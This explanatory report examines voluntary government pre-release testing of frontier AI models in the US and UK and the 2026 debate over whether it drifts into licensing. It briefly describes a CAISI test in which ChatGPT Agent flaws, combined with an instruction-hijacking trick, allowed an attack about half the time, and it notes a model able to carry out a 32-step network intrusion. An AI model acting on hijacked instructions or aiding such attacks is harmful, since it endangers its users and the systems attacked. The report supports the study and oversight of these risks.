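# Voluntary government testing of AI models and the fear that it leads to licensing

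## What is voluntary government testing, and how does it differ from a licence?

In voluntary government testing, a company gives a state institute access to a new AI model, usually before its public release, and government scientists look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The company can legally refuse, and the institute has no power to stop the release. The programmes cover frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at least as capable as the best available at the time. Institutes in the United States and Britain have tested such models before release since 2024.

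A licence is permission that a company must get from an authority before it may release a model or, in stricter versions, build one. Think tanks, investors and some officials have warned that voluntary testing would grow into licensing. The warning became more persuasive in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing and, within two weeks, the Commerce Department required an export licence for models made by Anthropic, a leading American developer. Whether the warning was right depends partly on what happens in a test and what a licence would add to it.

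### What happens in a test

The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both depend on agreements with developers for early access to models.

That access can go well beyond what a customer gets. The developer of a public model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, uses other software to screen conversations, and may ban accounts that misuse it. These safeguards hide what the model could do for someone who got past them, so developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave UK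 AISI for tests of its protections against biological misuse: a variant without certain guardrails, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy guidance. OpenAI also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse and switched off its account bans for them, and real attackers have none of these advantages.

CAISI's remit is fairly narrow. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". UK AISI began with a wider list. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's review of its first year, also includes models that manipulate people's beliefs and models that carry out long chains of actions with little human oversight.

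The methods range from quick to laborious. Automated tests put large sets of questions to a model, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. In "capture the flag" exercises, the model has to find an item hidden in a target computer system. Specialists also spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift studies are the slowest method. They measure how much a model helps people beyond what they could manage without it. Researchers set a harmless stand-in task and compare people who have the model with people who have, say, only an internet search engine.

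FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent example of these question sets, DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the government testers. It has 600 chemistry questions about procedures that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which got about half of the answers right, while the best got about 67%. The models mostly answered even when they had recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Results like these give an official some information about risk, but there is no agreed score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. There is also no settled way to measure uplift. NIST published draft guidance on this only on 24 November 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until 22 February. After its first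 year, UK AISI thought the science was too young for a test to certify that a model is safe.

Time limits what a test can cover. UK AISI sorted its work into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with some manual work take one to two weeks. The deepest tests, with full teams of experts and perhaps an uplift study, can take several weeks. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed a voluntary testing period for models with new hacking abilities, and had in mind two or three weeks before release. That would be enough for the first two tiers but could easily be too short for the third.

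### Who sees the results, and what the developer does with them

The developer usually hears about flaws directly and can act quickly. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. Combined with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions, the flaws allowed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards ran from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings and more than a dozen vulnerability reports. This account is OpenAI's own, though NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also credits the testing with "concrete security improvements".

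Test results also reach other parts of government. Evaluators from other agencies may join CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. Some of the work can take place in classified settings. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

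The public sees much less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one developer whose outside testers included CAISI and UK AISI let evaluators publish independently, but only after it had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. CAISI has been more open about foreign models, and the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises its public comparisons of Chinese and American systems. In June 2026, the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports while it implemented the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

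After receiving the findings, a developer may fix the model, delay it or release it unchanged. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center tried to count how often companies respond. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, they reviewed 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and independent testing organisations, and judged that 179 findings pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of these, they could find no specific public response that the company itself tied to the finding. This measure is strict, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw would count as having done nothing. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that an adverse finding normally delays a release. The researchers also checked whether 211 adverse findings had affected government policy, and found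 that one had led to binding action.

### The American agreements

The programme began on 29 August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after their release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to both companies. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

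After the change of president, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI on 3 June 2025, complaining that national security had long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI kept the institute's central task of making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating their models.

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's directives. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total also includes evaluations done after release.

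CAISI remained weak for a body with such access. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article, puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, when UK AISI had almost six times as much. Congress had not written CAISI's duties into law, and no company or federal agency was legally required to listen to it. The Commerce Department had also taken down the part of its website that described the three new agreements, without explaining why. By late October the office had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

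### Five arrangements, from a test to a licence

Governments can use five arrangements to learn about a model or control it. These differ in what the state can demand and in what happens to a developer that refuses.

| Arrangement | Who may refuse | Who may block a release | What a refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Any developer | Nobody | No legal penalty; possible damage to reputation |
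| Mandatory reporting | No covered developer may withhold the report, but it may decline a government test | Nobody | A penalty for the missing report |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | No covered developer | Nobody, whatever the result | A penalty for the missing test, and perhaps a delay if the law puts the test before release |
| Approval of each model | No developer that wants to release the model | The authority, one model at a time | That model stays off the market |
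| Licensing of the developer | No company that wants to do the licensed work | The authority, for everything the licence covers | The company loses the right to do that work at all |

Refusing voluntary testing can still harm a developer. Ball and Frazier imagine the headline "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate", and they expect developers to cooperate partly to avoid such coverage and partly to prevent a compulsory regime. They also doubt that the president could order developers to submit to vetting under existing law.

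The United States has already tried mandatory reporting. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence. Ball and Frazier call the order a testing requirement. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe it more exactly as a duty to report certain test results to regulators. A worrying result gave officials no new power over a model's release. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

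A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, comes close to the third arrangement. As Transformer describes it, frontier developers would have to retain a government-licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Only the auditor would need a licence, and the developer could release its model against the auditor's advice.

Carpenter and Ezell draw the clearest line between testing and licensing. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may proceed. If the regulator cannot refuse, the rule is a testing or reporting requirement, however burdensome. A regulator that can refuse but requires no tests is controlling market entry in some other way, as many ordinary permits do.

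One model for AI licensing is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug company tests a new molecule on animals and then on people in successive phases, and submits a large dossier of evidence before the agency decides whether it may sell the drug. Companies follow the agency's methods because they need acceptable results to get to market. They also test more than they otherwise would, because the agency usually sets a higher bar than they would set for themselves. Most of the cost of such a regime therefore lies in the experiments that come before the decision. An AI developer might face the same 600 chemistry questions under voluntary testing and under an approval requirement, but under the requirement it could not release the model if the authority disliked the answers.

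The FDA's approval requirement applies more to the drug than to the firm that makes it. Some AI proposals that Carpenter and Ezell list go further and would require a licence to develop models or run large data centres. One reason to regulate development is that a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it, whereas a failed drug on a laboratory shelf endangers few people. But approval also requires a clearly defined product, and a model is hard to define because a customer can change what it can do by retraining it or attaching new tools. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval regulation is good, but they conclude that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI badly.

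Testing and approval also differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under approval, a company must first produce evidence that satisfies the authority. Under voluntary testing, it may go ahead unless somebody shows that its model is dangerous, and even then nothing compels it to stop. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* treats this burden of proof as the central fault of testing, and quotes UK AISI's own admission that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". Opponents of licensing can use the same admission to argue that if the tests cannot establish that a model is safe, an authority that had to rely on them would often be guessing.

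### Licensing in practice without a licensing law

De facto licensing means that developers wait for officials to agree before releasing a model, even though no rule requires permission. Testing would still be voluntary by law, so evidence of de facto licensing has to come from how companies and officials behave.

A delayed release is weak evidence by itself that voluntary testing works as a licence. Companies postpone releases for many reasons, including to repair flaws the testers found, which is an intended use of the test. It would be stronger evidence if a developer declared a model ready, officials asked it to wait, and it released the model after they consented. If this happened with several developers, one company's caution would no longer explain it. The best evidence would come from a developer that refused to wait. If the government responded by cancelling the developer's contracts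 or restricting its exports, other developers would learn that they needed consent, whatever the law said. If the developer lost nothing, that would count heavily against calling the arrangement a licence.

The behavior of drug companies hints at why waiting might spread. Carpenter and Ezell note that even a profitable firm takes care to behave well in front of the FDA, because its future income depends on products the agency has yet to approve. AI developers also keep returning to the same officials with new models. Although CAISI cannot withhold approval, other parts of the government can deny developers things they want.

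The words used to describe government testing are weak evidence of whether it is voluntary or a licence. The headline of SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) suggests compulsion, but the article correctly calls the reviews voluntary. Transformer describes the administration as "delaying then approving" OpenAI's GPT 5.6, which sounds like an approval regime but doesn't establish that OpenAI could not have gone ahead. Transformer also reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision. If officials can hold up a release without relying on the government's own testers, they have a veto based on little testing, which Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation would not cover.

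## Who warned that voluntary testing would become licensing, and what did they say?

The clearest warning came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency at the White House until March 2026. In May he reportedly told the president that a voluntary review of new models would be a licence in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Trump then cancelled the signing of an executive order on such reviews, hours before it was due to take place.

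Most of the think tanks on Sacks's side of the debate objected to requiring government approval before a release, rather than warning that voluntary testing would lead to it. Several of them recommended voluntary testing as the better choice. Earlier critics, from 2023 to 2025, mostly opposed bills, new agencies and President Biden's executive order, though a few criticized the testing institute itself. Opposing required approval doesn't show that a critic expected voluntary tests to lead to it.

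### 2023 to 2025: fear of a new regulator

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme, according to Daniel Lyons (2026) in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*. Neil Chilson, now head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, helped write a critique of such schemes that year, which he mentions in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* in his newsletter, Out of Control. In September 2023 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, warned that fear of a new technology could lead to a "new regulatory superstructure", according to the committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*. None of the three was discussing government testing, and the US AI Safety Institute did not yet exist.

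Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee on 21 March 2024 that Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to restrain AI instead of encouraging production, and that it treated new services as "guilty until proven innocent". He praised NIST for its voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, but worried that other officials would make that guidance binding. R Street's *Welcome to the Techlash* quotes his reminder that it was "not an open-ended mandate for widespread algorithmic regulation". His worry is close to the warning of 2026, but it concerns written guidance rather than model testing. Elsewhere Thierer argued that the country had managed without a federal internet agency and "does not need a Department of AI now", a line that reappears in R Street's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI*.

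Cruz criticized the testing institute more directly in July 2024, when the Senate Commerce Committee considered the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would write the institute into law. MeriTalk reported that he said the bill would codify "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by political officials and people from big technology companies. In his opening statement, which the committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he described regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that govern it. He said large AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government, and then applaud the new bureaucracy that protects them from competitors. Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair and a sponsor of the bill, described the institute's guidelines and tests as voluntary. The committee approved the bill on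 a voice vote.

According to Government Technology, Cruz also opposed a bill by his fellow Republican John Thune that would have had NIST monitor dangerous AI activity and given the Commerce Department enforcement power. His complaint in late 2024 more closely resembles Sacks's. He objected that a foreign research centre had helped shape NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* includes his claim that companies would in effect have to treat this guidance as "a regulatory framework", although NIST had written it as voluntary advice.

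Paul Winfree, a budget official in the first Trump administration, attacked the institute's existence in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024). He called it an "unaccountable new regulator" that Congress had neither created nor funded. He was responding to a letter in which ITI, a technology trade association, and ARI, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, urged Congress to authorise the institute's activities before the session ended (ITI and ARI, 2024). Winfree believed the companies behind the request wanted to choose their own regulator and use it against smaller rivals. The institute had no regulatory powers, so his argument depended on what it might become once Congress made it permanent.

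The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which the investor Marc Andreessen co-founded, lobbied hard against state AI laws in these years. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) lists the firm among those that had pressed Washington for months to override state rules. This lobbying doesn't show that Andreessen feared federal testing.

### May 2026: the case against required approval

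The debate changed in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In early May, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a government review of new models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then compared the idea to drug approval. Free-market think tanks responded within days, writing mainly about FDA-style approval.

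Delay was the most common objection. Daniel Castro wrote in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) that developers often work in cycles of months, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Chilson noted that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration, while many AI models come and go in 10 to 15 months. His main example was propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance also cited the FDA. In *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he wrote that the agency approves about as many drugs a year as it did a decade ago, although the number in testing has risen from about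 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000.

These comparisons overstate the delay that an AI review would probably cause. The 10 to 15 years include all the laboratory research and clinical trials, while the draft order that Trump declined to sign gave the government at most 90 days. The critics' point about incentives is stronger. Chilson and Marchand both argue that officials have reason to ask for more tests because they expect blame if they approve something harmful. Few people blame them for the benefits lost to a delay. An official with the power to block a model would have the same incentive.

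Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute on 8 May, expected government approval to protect the largest developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb compliance costs much more easily than a start-up. He thought this was why economists were less surprised than most when Altman asked for licensing. He also expected companies to make their products more alike to meet the licence's terms. Chilson thought licensing would probably hurt university laboratories and open-source developers too. This objection is weaker if the rule covers only the most capable models, since it would then mainly affect companies that can already pay for extensive testing.

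Others worried about political favouritism. Castro cited a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, and argued that it would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all the company's commercial releases. Developers would then compete on their standing with officials as well as on the quality of their models. Turner Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, suggested that an administration might first ask a company to show that its model would not help build a cyberweapon, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Cato Institute's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch Over Speech* (2026) warned of censorship and the use of approval as a political weapon. After the administration moved against Anthropic in June, Thierer expressed the same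 fear about "politically unfavored actors" in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

Castro and Chilson also made a constitutional argument. AI models produce information, so they are closer to publishing than to medicine, and American law generally punishes unlawful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission beforehand. Chilson thought requiring approval for such tools sounded like an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. This objection is much weaker against a test that developers can refuse, but it would become relevant if they could not refuse in practice.

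Some critics doubted that approval would make anyone safer. Lyons argued that a drug has fixed chemical properties, whereas a language model can behave differently across a nearly endless range of inputs, so a certificate would give "at most a false sense of security". Castro noted that people could still download powerful models released abroad. Lyons preferred to rely on developers' own caution, backed by lawsuits when their products do harm. Anthropic had found the danger in Mythos through its own testing and restricted the model without a government order, but this shows only that one developer was careful with one model.

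A few writers described how a modest review could grow. Loesel's example was China, where the government began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for generative AI in 2023. By his account, the registry was meant to be light, but regulators came to withhold approval until a model's safety and ideology satisfied them. Chinese companies had to register from the start, however, so the example shows a mandatory filing becoming a licence, not a voluntary test becoming mandatory. Carvao (2026) warned in a Forbes column of 6 May, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, that without clear limits "a safety review can drift into a licensing regime". He supported testing before release, and wanted Congress to define which models it covered and how long it could take. Juan Londono, a Cato analyst, argued that if the administration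 abandoned its light touch over Mythos, it would probably impose harsher rules when stronger models arrived.

### Voluntary testing as the alternative

Several of these critics wanted the government to keep testing models. Castro asked Congress to give CAISI more money. Loesel called its voluntary evaluations an "off-ramp" that would let the administration deal with the danger without holding models back for political concessions. Chilson supported voluntary testing and early access for people who defend computer systems. *AI Vetting*, from the foreign policy think tank CEPA, accepted vetting if it was voluntary and did not hinder development or investment.

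Castro did see a risk that could follow voluntary testing. Many frontier developers hold government contracts, and he thought officials might add conditions to those contracts instead of passing a rule. There would be no formal licence, but companies would be unsure how much control the government had over their releases. This was the closest he came to Sacks's argument, and he still recommended the tests.

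Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier had set out the most detailed alternative on 5 May. Ball had been a senior AI adviser in the White House science office (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026), and Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. In their "kick the tires" proposal, the two or three weeks of voluntary testing before a model's release would give possible victims time to prepare. If CAISI found that the model would expose important computer systems to attack, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend them.

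CISA's director would then decide whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, the director could draw on an existing federal fund to help state governments, companies and others find and repair their weaknesses. Ball and Frazier thought that the release of a model like Mythos would probably qualify. UK AISI had found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. The plan needed no new law, but CISA would have to protect the information developers gave it, because they would stop cooperating if it leaked.

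Ball and Frazier, like Sacks, wanted to avoid compulsory testing, but they argued that a voluntary framework was the one "most likely to keep a mandatory one off the table". They thought a working voluntary test would remove much of the demand for a compulsory one, particularly if it prevented a disaster that would make the public insist on stricter rules. Sacks, by contrast, thought that once officials were used to reviewing models, they could more easily make the review compulsory. Ball later concluded that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary approval regime, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*.

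The table sorts the main statements by what each speaker opposed.

| Speaker | Date | What the speaker opposed | Position on voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz | July 2024 | The bill to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent | Distrusted the institute and the companies supporting it |
| Paul Winfree | October 2024 | The institute itself | Saw the testing body as a regulator in the making |
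| David Sacks | May 2026 | A voluntary review of up to 90 days | Feared that it would act as a licence and later become mandatory |
| Thierer | March 2024 | Biden's order and its use of the Defense Production Act | Favoured voluntary standards; did not discuss model tests |
| Ross Marchand | 6 May 2026 | Required approval | Did not discuss it |
| Lyons | 8 May 2026 | Required approval | Preferred developers' own tests and lawsuits |
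| Ball and Frazier | 5 May 2026 | Mandatory vetting | Proposed it as the alternative |
| Loesel | 7 May 2026 | Required approval | Proposed it as the alternative |
| Castro | May 2026 | Required approval | Proposed it, with more money for CAISI |
| Neil Chilson | May 2026 | Required approval | Supported it |

### David Sacks and the cancelled signing

Sacks had criticised the idea of government approvals on his podcast, *All-In*, earlier in May. He accepted that the concerns about Mythos were legitimate, but said that approvals before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. He thought "AI ideologues or doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, were using Mythos to build something permanent in Washington. *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report in The Standard, reports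 these remarks. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) gives some support to Sacks's claim about the companies. It reports that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.5, a model almost as capable as Mythos, to approved partners, though on looser terms than Anthropic's.

The order that Trump planned to sign on Thursday 21 May let developers choose whether to give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. It did not require approval, and the drafters had added a sentence stating that nothing in the section authorised a mandatory licence. On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe in *AI Governance by Phone Call* how the White House cancelled the ceremony roughly three hours beforehand, when some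 executives were already in the air.

*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, Politico, 2026) gives the fullest account of Sacks's part. He had joined a review of the order's text that week, and White House officials believed he would support it. On Wednesday night he began to raise concerns, including that the voluntary arrangement might one day become mandatory. The next morning he called the president without telling the staff and, in one official's words, "derailed it". He told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and that federal review before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Kahn, citing Politico, adds that Sacks feared a de facto licensing regime and thought a future administration could easily make the procedure mandatory. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and Sacks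 did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

His prediction about de facto licensing was plausible for a 90-day review. Chilson had pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. Competitors could release several models while a company waited the full 90 days, and if officials expected it to wait, its right to refuse would mean little in practice. The prediction about a later administration is harder to assess. A future president would inherit testers, procedures and a definition of which models to test, which would make a mandate easier to run. But if Ball and Frazier were right to doubt the president's power to compel such tests, making them mandatory might require an act of Congress, not just a new order.

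Sacks's call was probably not the only reason for the cancellation. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*). Industry officials had pressed the White House to cut the 90 days to 14, and people in industry also questioned why the Treasury would lead the work on security flaws. Four people told Politico that the delay happened partly because several chief executives could not attend at short notice.

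The roles of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are disputed. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded Trump not to sign the order. Axios reported that all three spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and Semafor's sources said the three had persuaded the White House to call off the order. Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, called the claim false. He said that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg, too, had spoken to the president only afterwards. Several outlets agree on the calls, but they relied on anonymous sources, and both denials are specific about timing.

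Kahn reports that two other developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had indicated support for the voluntary system. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, had told reporters the week before that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". The industry was therefore divided, and two of the companies most likely to be tested did not see the order as a licence they had to resist.

Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded to Sacks that a voluntary programme can become a template for a mandatory one, that 90 days was a real burden, and that officials who chose which organisations received a model early could favour some over others. They still thought the order was worth these drawbacks. Without it, they argued, the government would still seek access to models, but through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They also argued that after a serious AI-enabled attack,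 a White House with no settled process would improvise one in a panic. Some evidence already supported the first part of this argument. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, even though there was no order on testing.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, and this time Sacks praised it. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks had secured a 30-day window and a voluntary framework limited to advanced models, while others pushed to make it mandatory. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases. He also pointed to the sentence about licensing as reassurance.

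That sentence was also in the May draft, so it can't explain why he changed his mind. The shorter window and narrower scope probably explain it, but they address only his worry about delay. A later administration could make a 30-day review mandatory as easily as a 90-day one. Thierer observed in 2024 that a new president can change an executive order "with the stroke of a pen", including any assurance it contains.

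Some people with quite different politics from Sacks also doubted that the new scheme was voluntary. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a June essay on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the shorter window but called the scheme "a de facto mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance and permitting requirement". Sacks continued to oppose requiring approval. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he argued for disciplining developers through product liability, the law that lets people sue over harmful products.

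### The Trump supporters who wanted approval

Sacks also faced opposition from people in Trump's own coalition who thought voluntary testing was too weak. Three days before the planned signing, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published details of a letter from more than 60 of the president's allies. They supported "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who signed the letter, said explicitly that it was a demand for required approval as well as compulsory tests. The signatories compared the most powerful AI systems with nuclear technology and aviation, and objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public.

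Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter. Other signatories included the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, dozens of pastors and regional activists, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it had an interest in the outcome. It called for mandatory government review with the power to block a release in *FLI President on White House Executive Order* (2026).

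The same institute released a poll of Republican voters on 22 May, the day after the cancelled signing. It found that 79% wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that pose a national security threat. The question about blocking described the models as a threat, which made it easier to agree with. The 79% figure doesn't show whether those voters wanted compulsory tests.

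Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had asked Congress in 2024 to authorise the testing institute, put that choice to Republican voters more directly in a poll. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported on 14 May that 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% preferred that companies test voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing before release. The group promoted the results as support for stronger oversight in Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*. Both polls came from organisations that wanted stricter rules, and neither measured how much delay or political control voters would accept in exchange for testing. Still, a majority that large suggests that a politician who made testing compulsory would have little to fear from Republican voters.

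## By what steps could a voluntary test become a requirement?

David Sacks's warning in May 2026 was a slippery-slope argument, which holds that one step may be harmless but makes a harmful step more likely. Such arguments have a poor reputation because people who make them often don't explain how the first step would lead to the second. The law professor Eugene Volokh tried to explain this in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose.

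On this definition, the question is whether later presidents, legislators and judges will keep to the distinction between a test that a developer may refuse and one that it may not. Replying that A and B are different doesn't settle that, even though the difference is clear.

Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. He lists six ways this could happen and finds only two fairly plausible. The government would know which houses to search, which makes confiscation cheaper, and the register might provide legal grounds for those searches. He is less convinced that registration would change attitudes to gun ownership, seem too small a change to resist, give gun-control campaigners momentum, or reduce the number of gun owners who vote. He also notes that a first step can make the second less likely.

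Volokh wrote mostly about legislatures and courts and did not look closely at executive decisions, which have mattered most in American AI policy. A president can act faster than Congress, and the next president can reverse the action just as quickly. Volokh also points out that the fear can itself do harm, because a policy that most people think beneficial may fail when a few decisive people worry about what will follow. If Sacks's call to Trump was decisive in the cancellation of the May signing, that was an example.

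A voluntary test could become a requirement in at least five ways. Only the first needs a new law or order. The others could produce de facto licensing while developers formally keep the right to refuse.

### A later government makes the process compulsory

A government that wants mandatory testing has to find testers, write confidentiality rules and decide which models to test. A voluntary programme does this work in advance. This is Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism, and it matters if practical difficulties hold mandatory testing back more than political opposition or missing legal powers do.

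A voluntary programme could also change what people think. Volokh, in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, argues that when a rule exists, people tend to infer that the reasons behind it are probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Voters who hear that government scientists examine most new frontier models may conclude that an unexamined one is dangerous. The work of running a voluntary programme could also lead to a requirement. Volokh's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* describes how a middle position can fail because it is too burdensome to run. CAISI has to negotiate with each developer separately, and it had to renegotiate its first two agreements after the change of president, so officials might come to prefer one rule for everybody.

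The clearest sign of this route would be a bill or order that kept the voluntary programme's testers, definitions and deadlines and removed only the right to refuse. A bill that created a new regulator with its own tests would be weaker evidence, because its sponsors might have written it even without the voluntary programme. CAISI could hardly run compulsory tests for a whole industry on about $15 million a year, so a budget much larger than voluntary testing requires would also suggest that somebody was planning for compulsory testing.

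The best objection is Ball and Frazier's argument that a successful voluntary test removes much of the demand for a compulsory one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on events. If every developer cooperates and nothing goes badly wrong, a mandate would add little. But suppose one developer refuses, and criminals then use its model in a serious attack. The voluntary programme would have shown that testing is feasible, and the attack would make the right to refuse look reckless. Even then, the programme might not be the main cause of a mandate. Many of Trump's supporters wanted mandatory testing before he signed any order, and they could have got it without the voluntary programme.

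### Officials use another power to punish refusal

Officials who cannot compel a test may still be able to pressure a developer if they control something it needs and it believes they would withhold it. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Skadden note that the June order sets no penalty for staying out. But they warn that a developer that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner, one of the organisations that receive a model before the public does. Officials could also use export licences as leverage, which the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models that same month.

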